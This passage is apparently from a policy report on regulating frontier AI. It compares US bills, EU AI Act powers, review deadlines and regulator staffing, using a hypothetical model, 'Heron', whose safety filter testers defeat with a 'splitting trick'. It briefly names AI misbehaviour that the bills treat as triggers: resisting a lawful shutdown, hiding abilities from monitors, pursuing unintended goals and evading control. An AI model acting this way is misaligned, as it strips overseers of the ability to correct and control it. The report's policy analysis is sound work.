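| Senate draft (unpublished) | A model the government judges unsafe | The government, details undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Federal court |

### Powers already in law

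An export-control letter requires the company to apply for a licence and wait, and it has no expiry date. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency decisions, so Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the Fable directive, starts at a disadvantage.

The EU requires no approval before release, but since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to intervene in stages. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92. Article 93 lets it require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only if its test raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it carries the burden of proof. The company can challenge the decision in the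 EU's courts, but must normally obey it in the meantime.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, Larkfield could be fined up to €60 million, which is less than the $100 million it earns from a month's head start with Heron. Losing the European market would be a bigger threat, but the Commission has no deadline at any of the stages, and Heron would stay on sale throughout. Once Larkfield had published the weights, a recall would achieve little.

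The AI Office first used these powers within four weeks. Mondaq dates its first formal requests for information to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

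The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in Europe, considers misleading. Mondaq describes requests to model developers as binding and says that ignoring one can lead to a fine. Nobody has yet reported a test, a restriction or a fine resulting from these requests. They show that the AI Office will ask questions quickly, but its ability to follow up with a restriction while a model is still new remains untested.

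### Reviews before release

The American AI Security Act is the only current bill that combines a compulsory review of every covered model with a fixed deadline. Commerce would write the regulations and the NSA would review the models. Developers would hand over the model along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That list does not include loss of control over a model, which is one of the four dangers in the EU code.

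Representative Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. Under his proposal, the NSA would not have to find that a catastrophe was near, because developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, whatever they concerned. That would give the agency far more influence over an ordinary release than the other bills give anyone. In return, the time limit is strict, with a single extension of 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

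Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing a year earlier. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, make it mandatory above a compute threshold and fine companies daily for releasing a model without complying. As described, the bill would require developers to take part in testing but not to pass. It would delay a release only for as long as an untested model counted as non-compliant. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, so the senators saw the programme partly as a way to learn what a lasting law should contain.

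An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, went further than either. Introduced by Mitt Romney and four colleagues, it would have let a new Commerce Department office prohibit a release after a review of up to 90 days. The office would have had to explain a refusal. The company could then have asked for a second review of up to 90 days or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would also have had 90 days. The initial review period would have started when the office accepted the company's notice, so an overloaded office could have gained time by delaying acceptance. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

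### Orders that suspend a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it does not require review before release. The risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

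The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary can pick the officer who runs it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making new findings.

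Under this bill, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The Fable shutdown lasted 19 days, so an identical order could end before a judge could assess the evidence. Once there was a final order, one federal trial court in Washington would hear the case quickly, but it could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

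In other respects the bill would improve on what happened in June. Each order would have to describe the danger and state what would end it. Congress would get a copy within three days, and the public would see final orders with sensitive details removed. The Secretary could also restrict a model in part, for example by allowing only vetted water utilities to use Heron. If Commerce had published test methods, it would have to apply them before making a final finding. Unfortunately, it could avoid this duty by publishing none.

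The order would also cover later models that the same company trained largely on the suspended model's answers, so the company could not use them to get around the suspension. It would not bind a rival that had independently trained a model the same way.

The bill's emergency orders would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year fall below it, so Commerce could not use an emergency order against them however dangerous they were. For models above the threshold, these orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company with a smaller model would get none of the bill's hearings and deadlines, and could still receive an export-control letter. Commerce might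 still be able to send one for a larger model by citing concern about foreign military intelligence, as it did in June, because that may not count as an imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA. The Secretary could use it only after something has gone wrong, such as a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These harm thresholds are far lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, and the other triggers require no harm. The response must be proportionate and could range from slowing the model down to switching it off.

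A company would have 48 hours to object, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the objection would fail. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would have no expiry date, so if the department did nothing, the model would stay offline until a judge intervened.

This bill could hardly ever stop a first release. Heron has caused no incident on June 1, and incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A covered company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and if that phrase means the particular model, no new model could meet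 the threshold. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule.

Under the FRONTIER Act, defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. The Kill Switch Act would set the penalty at up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rates, fines for a single violation would wipe out Larkfield's $100 million head start in ten days under the first bill and five under the second.

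### A judge before the order

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and every other agency would lose the power to suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

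The draft suits Anthropic, which lost its two best models because of a letter that no judge had seen. It is also the design most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because it follows the procedure that the Supreme Court requires of film censors. Its weakness is speed. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but Commerce would first need to assemble evidence that a judge could follow, and Heron would be on sale in the meantime. Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. The draft concerns the risk of such harm, so the lack of past cases is weak evidence of how often the power would apply, but a judge with no precedents might well be reluctant to issue an order.

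Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a stronger measure, a bill to let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The decision could be challenged in federal court. Developers would also owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The senators have published no text, and Reuters' sources said the negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have. Having to sue after a refusal would put a company in a very different position than if the government had to sue first, even if the same judge heard the case.

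### Who carries the doubt

Test results will often leave a model's safety in doubt, and the burden of proof then determines what happens. In the earlier example of 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, the chance that a model was the dangerous one was about 30% if it failed one test, 77% if it failed two independent tests, and about 1% if it passed.

If the government must show that a model is more likely than not too dangerous to release, it can block the model that failed twice but not the one that failed once. If the developer must instead show a 95% chance that the model is safe, the model that failed once cannot be released either, because its chance of being safe is only 70%. The model with no failures can be released under both rules. The choice of rule therefore decides whether models with one bad result can be released, and those will be most of the models that fail anything.

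The American bills make this harder to predict because their tests depend on risk. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to decide whether a 30% chance that Heron is dangerous amounts to a foreseeable near-term risk of catastrophe. Commerce would say that it plainly does, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 30% chance of being unsafe. Larkfield would reply that the 30% is the chance that its safeguards are inadequate, and that the chance of an attack killing 50 people is far smaller. The "adequate evidence" standard in the FRONTIER Act leaves the same argument open, though the Secretary would hear it first.

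### Heron and a regulator that needs 75 days

Suppose government testers need 75 days to examine Heron properly and would discover the splitting trick only at the end. Larkfield gives them the model on May 2 and hopes to release it on June 1.

Under the American AI Security Act, the first 30 days end on June 1. The NSA takes its extension to July 1, when Larkfield may release Heron. The testers find the trick on July 16, after customers have been using the model for 15 days. Larkfield has lost a month's head start and the water utilities have waited a month for a useful tool, just as they would have if the review had worked, but the filter is no better than it was in May. If Larkfield published the weights on July 1, the finding comes too late to help.

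The NSA might avoid this by issuing rushed recommendations on day 60, such as delaying Heron's release until the tests are complete. If the final law treated that as a completed review, the deadline would do little to prevent delays.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require Larkfield to wait, so suppose it has voluntarily lent Heron to government testers. By June 1 they have confirmed that the model can find flaws in water-plant software, but they haven't broken the filter. The Secretary serves a provisional order that day, which can last until July 16, the day the testers finish. Larkfield can shorten that by requesting a hearing at once. The Secretary must then decide by July 1, and the order lapses seven days after the decision, on July 8 at the latest. To keep Heron off the market after that, the Secretary has to make final findings based on unfinished tests.

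If the order lapses, the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The discovery of the trick on July 16 would probably count as new facts, so Commerce could act again. Under the other bill, the NSA could do so only if Larkfield changed the model substantially. However, the Secretary may never have had the power to issue the first order, because cutting off one city's water might not seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

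### When silence means yes, and when it means no

If Congress changed one clause of the American AI Security Act so that Heron had to wait for the NSA's answer, Heron would come out on July 16 at the earliest, plus the time needed to repair the filter. For one model, 15 extra days is a modest delay for catching the flaw.

Suppose one team of testers takes 75 days to review a model and developers submit 20 models a year. If developers may release a model after 60 days without a decision, all 20 come out before their reviews are finished. If they must wait for approval, the team clears four models in the first year and 16 are left waiting. Reviewing those 16 would take 1,200 days, more than three years, even if developers submitted nothing new, and most would be obsolete by then. A slow regulator is therefore weak when the default is release, but when the default is refusal its delays amount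 to a ban that nobody voted for. Hiring more teams shortens the queue, but each review still takes 75 days, so a regulator also needs to start early or have a shorter test for models that differ little from their predecessors.

American drug law has tried both allowing and blocking a release when the regulator is late. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or postponed the date, which it could do for up to 180 days. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, did not think the evidence showed that it was safe. She repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.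 Later in 1962 Congress abolished the automatic release and required the FDA's consent.

Kelsey prevented automatic approval by prolonging the review, and a less stubborn official would have let the drug through. The American AI Security Act allows only one extension, which seems to leave the NSA less room to do the same. Still, an agency can get more time if it has another way to stop a company. Merging companies often withdraw and resubmit their filings to give antitrust officials more time, because they may otherwise be sued. A developer might likewise choose to wait after its 60 days ran out, because Commerce could still send an export-control letter.

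Lawmakers could let a release go ahead if the regulator misses its deadline and the developer can switch the model off, but still require approval before weights are published, since a late finding would be useless. That would confine the risk of a delay becoming a ban to releases that cannot be undone. It would also fall hardest on open models, whose developers often have the least money to spend on waiting.

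### The bills as Congress changes hands

As of early December, none of the American bills is law. They expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its author, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before January and becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat next month, so the bill is likely to be reintroduced if it fails. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is in the Energy and Commerce Committee with 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The original bill would override state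 rules on frontier AI risk. His co-author Lori Trahan has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she has not yet published the text, and Obernolte may not support it.

The American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence committees in November, which leaves it almost no time. Anthropic's draft has no public sponsor. In January the Senate majority passes from the Republicans, who include the negotiators Thune and Cruz, to the Democrats, who include the third negotiator, Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who took no part in the talks, could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her framework, published in October, calls for continuous testing by government and outside groups, but Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, according to an aide, the means of enforcement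 were still to be worked out.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would set a stricter default than any of these. It would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public, so any delay by Congress would extend the pause.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump, whose June order disclaimed any compulsory preclearance, can veto any bill that passes.

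## What staff, money and expertise would each approach need?

The approach Congress chooses largely determines how many staff a regulator needs. A dozen people could run an office that only receives notices, but an office that approves every release needs testers as skilled as the developers' own, and enough of them to handle the busiest month of the year.

### The work behind each approach

| Approach | Task | Skills | Access, computing and clearances |
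|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Receive notices and chase missing details | Records staff, a few analysts | Secure storage |
| Notification | Check compute figures | Engineers who have run large training jobs | Chip counts, running times, model sizes |
| Notification | Find developers that did not notify | Analysts of data centres and chip sales | Cloud companies' records, and clearances to read intelligence reports |
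| Rules for companies | Read safety frameworks | AI researchers, risk managers | The full text, including what the public version leaves out |
| Rules for companies | Sort incident reports | Security engineers on call | The developer's logs |
| Rules for companies | Inspect | Examiners who know how AI companies work | Staff, buildings and internal models |
| Rules for companies | Take companies to court | Lawyers, expert witnesses | Power to demand documents |
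| Approval | Test every model | Specialists in hacking, biology, chemistry and AI | A copy without safeguards, many chips, clearances for weapons tests |
| Approval | Judge the safeguards | People skilled at breaking filters | The customers' version, and details of filters and account monitoring |
| Approval | Defend refusals | Lawyers, and scientists who can explain the tests to a judge | A full record of each test |

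Checking the compute figures that companies declare takes little time. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP brought in 100 notices a year and an engineer spent a week on each, two or three engineers could handle them all. Finding companies that did not notify the regulator is harder because analysts have no document to start from. They would have to study chip sales, electricity use and cloud companies' biggest customers, and investigate new models that are better than their declared training would suggest. Informed outsiders misjudged the compute behind Anthropic's models by a factor of three or more, so the analysts' estimates could be badly wrong.

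Rules for companies need more staff. Reading five developers' frameworks might take a few weeks a year, but California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 incidents at that company. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year and an engineer needed two days to sort each one, sorting them would take almost four full-time staff. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could occupy a whole team for months. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

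Inspection is the largest item. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a team of federal examiners inside each leading developer but does not specify the team's size. For example, six examiners at each of five companies would make 30. That total would grow with the number of companies but not with the number of models they release, which is a practical advantage over approval.

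An approval regulator would still need most of the staff in the upper rows, since it has to know which models are coming and who has failed to apply. It also needs people with security clearances, which limits hiring. American agencies can normally clear only citizens for secret work, and many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The UK AI Security Institute hires almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsors their visas. But it warns applicants that security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level ten. A newly arrived biologist could start testing a model's knowledge of pathogens at once, but might wait years to compare its answers with what intelligence agencies know about weapons. Some of this expertise can come from other agencies. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects CAISI to develop its tests for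 biological and nuclear weapons with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

### Today's regulators

| Body | People | Money | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff, mid-2026 | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including a loan | Standard ceiling of $195,200 (2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Most technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000 |
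| EU AI Office | 145 in July 2026, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance | 38 more posts proposed for 2027 | EU staff scales |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 outside experts | Advisers, who keep their other jobs | Not a staff post |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | SB 53 sets no staffing level | SB 53 charges developers no fee | State scales |
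| New York's Department of Financial Services | A new office for frontier AI | The department charges the banks and insurers it supervises | State scales |

CAISI was funded by a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that covered two fiscal years, the second of which ended in September. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) counts only the appropriation and puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and finds that Britain spends almost six times as much. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing.

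The body has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST now doubles as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Losing three senior officials would be serious for an agency this small, although critics quoted by the Associated Press worry more that officials close to the president might soften its findings.

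Transformer still rates CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. But the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing, so some of its findings may be secret, and the documents are better evidence of its visible influence than of its skill.

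Britain's weak point is that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The new British government is also breaking up the institute's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, estimated that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly.

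The EU's AI Office has legal powers that its UK counterpart lacks, but its staff must do much more than test models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI, who counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts can warn the office about a dangerous model, but they cannot replace staff because companies will be reluctant to show trade secrets to professors who may later advise a rival.

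The president's fiscal 2027 budget requests $27 million for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes H.R. 9363, which would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it. He said that nobody could yet know the right amount, while Transformer's sources blame a House rule that then capped new spending in such bills at $20 million.

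The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. Senate appropriators have proposed raising the budget of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, by about $77 million, MeriTalk reports. That increase is nearly eight times what CAISI gets from Congress.

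### An estimate of the testers approval would need

The number of testers depends on figures that nobody knows yet, so the following is an illustration and not a forecast. Assume that five developers each release six models a year, and that twelve evaluators spend five weeks on each:

*5 developers × 6 releases × 12 evaluators × 5 weeks = 1,800 person-weeks a year*

An evaluator who works 45 weeks a year supplies 45 of them, so the regulator needs 40 full-time evaluators. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

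| Change to the assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 40 |
| Each developer also ships 12 updates a year, and each gets a full review | 5,400 | 120 |
| The same updates get a one-week check by three people | 1,980 | 44 |
| Each review takes 11 weeks, about as long as the 75 days that Heron needed | 3,960 | 88 |
| Ten developers instead of five | 3,600 | 80 |

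The number of evaluators a regulator needs depends most on how it treats updates. It needs three times as many if every update counts as a new model, but only four more if most updates get a short check. The short check saves staff only if someone can tell within a week whether an update is minor, but the new tool Larkfield gives Heron in September would look minor on paper.

Releases also bunch together. If they arrived at random, about three reviews would be running at once on average, but more than three would be running about a third of the time. To cover every review 93% of the time, the regulator would need five teams, or 60 evaluators. Real releases probably bunch more than random ones because companies respond to rivals' launches with their own. In July, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released models in the same week. When releases bunch together, a regulator with 40 evaluators can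 either let some models wait or borrow people from reviews that have already begun.

Sixty person-weeks for each review may be too few. Apollo's work inside OpenAI took six people four months, or about 100 person-weeks, and covered a single danger. But CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with far fewer people than this estimate assumes. Those evaluations informed officials and developers, and none had to support a refusal in court.

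IFP's cost model gives a rough estimate of $21 million a year for 40 evaluators, six support staff, overheads, contractors and computing, slightly more than H.R. 9363 would provide for everything CAISI does. The estimate rises to about $31 million with 60 evaluators and about $63 million with 120. The $100 million in the draft act would cover even 120 evaluators, but would leave only $37 million for building the tests, writing standards and studying foreign models.

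IFP estimates that everything the administration has asked CAISI to do would cost up to $84 million. That includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. IFP reasons that a good test can last for many years, so CAISI could later move the engineers who build the tests to running them. That seems optimistic for hacking, since models keep solving exercises that testers expected to be hard for them.

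The cost model also seems to budget too little for computing, at 8% of personnel and overhead costs. In the 40-evaluator case, that is about $1.4 million a year. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours on older chips to search automatically for ways around the safeguards of GPT-5.6 alone. At $1.50 an hour, that search would cost about $1 million. A regulator that searched as hard on each of 30 models would need more than $30 million for chips, or the use of the developers' machines. Britain's AISI has less of a problem because it has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

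### How other industries' regulators manage

The FDA had about 19,000 employees at the start of 2025, before large cuts, and its reviewers approve around 50 entirely new drugs a year. Manufacturers pay for and run the trials, but the FDA's statisticians receive the data on individual patients, so they can redo the analysis. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to file an application with clinical data, and such fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs.

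Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when the FDA agreed to targets for how fast it would decide. The agency hired more reviewers, and the typical wait for approval fell from more than two years to about one. The faster decisions may have made approvals less safe. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who later examined the idea of an FDA for AI with Ezell, published an analysis with two colleagues. It found that drugs approved just before the agency's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the result.

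The FAA has a much smaller aircraft certification staff, about 1,300 people, and charges American manufacturers nothing. It manages by letting the manufacturer's own engineers check much of the design on the government's behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. About 45 FAA employees oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

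The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first described it to the FAA as a modest system. The company later made it much more powerful and let it act on the reading of a single sensor, and the FAA's engineers did not know how far the design had changed. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before both crashes. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules in 2020 and gave the FAA a say over whom manufacturers appoint to this role.

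Oversight of the 737 MAX failed because Boeing changed the design after the FAA had reviewed it, and too few officials were left to notice. Delegating work to manufacturers' engineers was not itself the cause, since the FAA had done so for decades while flying became safer. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, and a regulator with 38 safety specialists, like the AI Office, depends even more on what companies choose to disclose.

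The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 2,800 employees for fewer than 100 commercial reactors. By law, it recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, partly through hourly charges for reviews. It keeps at least two inspectors at every plant and reassigns them after at most seven years. This inspection program is the closest existing model for placing examiners inside AI companies. But the commission's reviews of new designs can take several times as long as an AI model takes to become obsolete. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, applied for certification at the end of 2016, and the commission's staff finished their safety review in August 2020.

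All three agencies also regulate products whose failures they have studied for decades, and they can hire from large professions. Pharmacologists, aeronautical engineers and nuclear engineers have many employers, but people who can judge whether a frontier model has hidden abilities work mostly for the companies a regulator would oversee or for the few firms that audit them.

### Pay, borrowed staff and fees

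The UK institute exceeds ordinary civil-service pay by adding an allowance for technical staff. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, lists a top technical salary of £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. The institute has attracted former research leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it still pays less than those companies. For the United States, IFP suggests using special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers more than the standard ceiling.

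Paying each of 40 evaluators an extra $200,000 would cost $8 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two hours. But pay is not the only obstacle. Someone thinking of leaving Anthropic, selling their shares and moving to Washington may be put off by how short Burns's tenure was. H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law, and Transformer argues that this stability might help recruitment.

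Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, prefers short "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time and then return to industry. This suits people who would never accept a government career, and it keeps the staff's knowledge current. But an engineer on leave from OpenAI would either see Anthropic's unreleased models or have to stay away from the work that most needs an expert. With five leading companies, recusal from their own employer's models could rule out a fifth of the work for each seconded employee, or much more if the rules also covered direct competitors. Staff from universities and other agencies have fewer conflicts. IFP regards such staff loans as a stopgap that would not support even its smallest version of CAISI, at $26 million a year.

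The leading developers could easily pay fees. Splitting the $21 million cost across 30 releases a year would come to about $700,000 per release, less than half a percent of the rental cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. An annual charge per company would work better than a charge per release, which developers could avoid by hiding updates. A regulator funded by fees may come to see developers as customers, and the FDA's experience suggests that developers will want faster reviews in return. Still, compulsory fees are safer than donations, which companies could stop if they disliked CAISI's findings. The EPIC Act, a bill that IFP supports, would allow such donations by creating a foundation through which companies and charities could fund projects at NIST.

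Commerce could also fund CAISI without action by Congress. IFP points out that NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories, roughly 70% of it flexible. Giving CAISI $84 million would use about 11% of the flexible money, which other laboratories would lose.

### Outside testers and automated tests

Governments can let private firms do the testing and only check those firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure and the national accreditation service certify those that meet them. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other governments and independent testers already use. If everyone used the same tools, an official could easily rerun a firm's test.

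Private firms can pay more than governments and expand faster, but they recruit from the same small group of people. The White House accord gives companies until the end of 2026 to hire outside auditors, and their new oversight committees are due to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Several of the world's richest companies are therefore looking for auditors while CAISI is trying to recruit. Accreditation would still require capable officials to redo a sample of the firms' tests, and the 45 people who oversaw 1,500 at Boeing were too few.

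Governments could also share the work. The American and British institutes have agreed to share research and tests, and if each accepted the other's results on some dangers, neither would have to test every model for everything. The 17-day interruption that began in September makes this plan risky for the British, who would need guaranteed access before giving up any of their own tests.

AI can already do part of an evaluator's job. Testers read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a task, guessed the answer or failed because the question was flawed. Checking only the final answer can miss a serious mistake an agent made along the way, according to Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press. An AI system could read every step of thousands of attempts, which no human team has time to do.

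Suppose three of the five weeks in a review go on running tests and reading the results, and AI cuts that part by 80%. The review then takes 2.6 weeks, and the regulator needs 21 evaluators instead of 40. The remaining work is harder to automate because it involves choosing what to look for, arguing with the company and answering for the decision. The best AI systems for reading the results also come from the companies under review, and a model might miss faults that it shares with the model it grades. Officials could lower this risk by using systems from two rival developers and checking a random sample by hand. Automation also moves the cost from salaries to chips, and most of these agencies have little money for chips.

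### Notices that nobody has time to read

CAISI could not run compulsory reviews of every frontier model on its present budget. One team of 12 can finish nine full reviews a year. If developers submit 30 models in a year, a rule requiring approval would leave 21 waiting, and a rule with a deadline would let developers release those 21 without review. If developers instead had to notify the regulator before release, the same team could choose the nine models that look most dangerous and prepare for them months ahead. A regulator with few staff gets more from notification and a few thorough reviews than from a duty to approve every model. The team will sometimes choose wrongly, and a model with an unexpected ability may be among the 21 it does not review.

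The case for notification is weaker if the regulator cannot afford even one team. OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' strange messages in late May and did not understand them until July, although they had the logs, the models and strong reasons to understand them. An official with a two-page summary would have done no better. Unread notices can also do harm, because they let politicians claim that the government is watching and create a store of company secrets that a thinly staffed office may not protect well.

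Even so, a notice keeps some value when nobody reads it on arrival. Developers have a reason to be accurate if they know investigators may compare their notices with internal records after an accident. OpenAI may find this now that California is contrasting the company's public count of incidents with its private one. Past notices would also help an agency justify a request for a bigger budget, and if the law allows sharing, another body may be able to use notices that the first cannot. For sorting notices, content matters more than length. Officials would not have known to put Heron among their nine from a compute figure alone, but a planned release date, a list of the tools it will have and its early hacking scores would probably have been enough.
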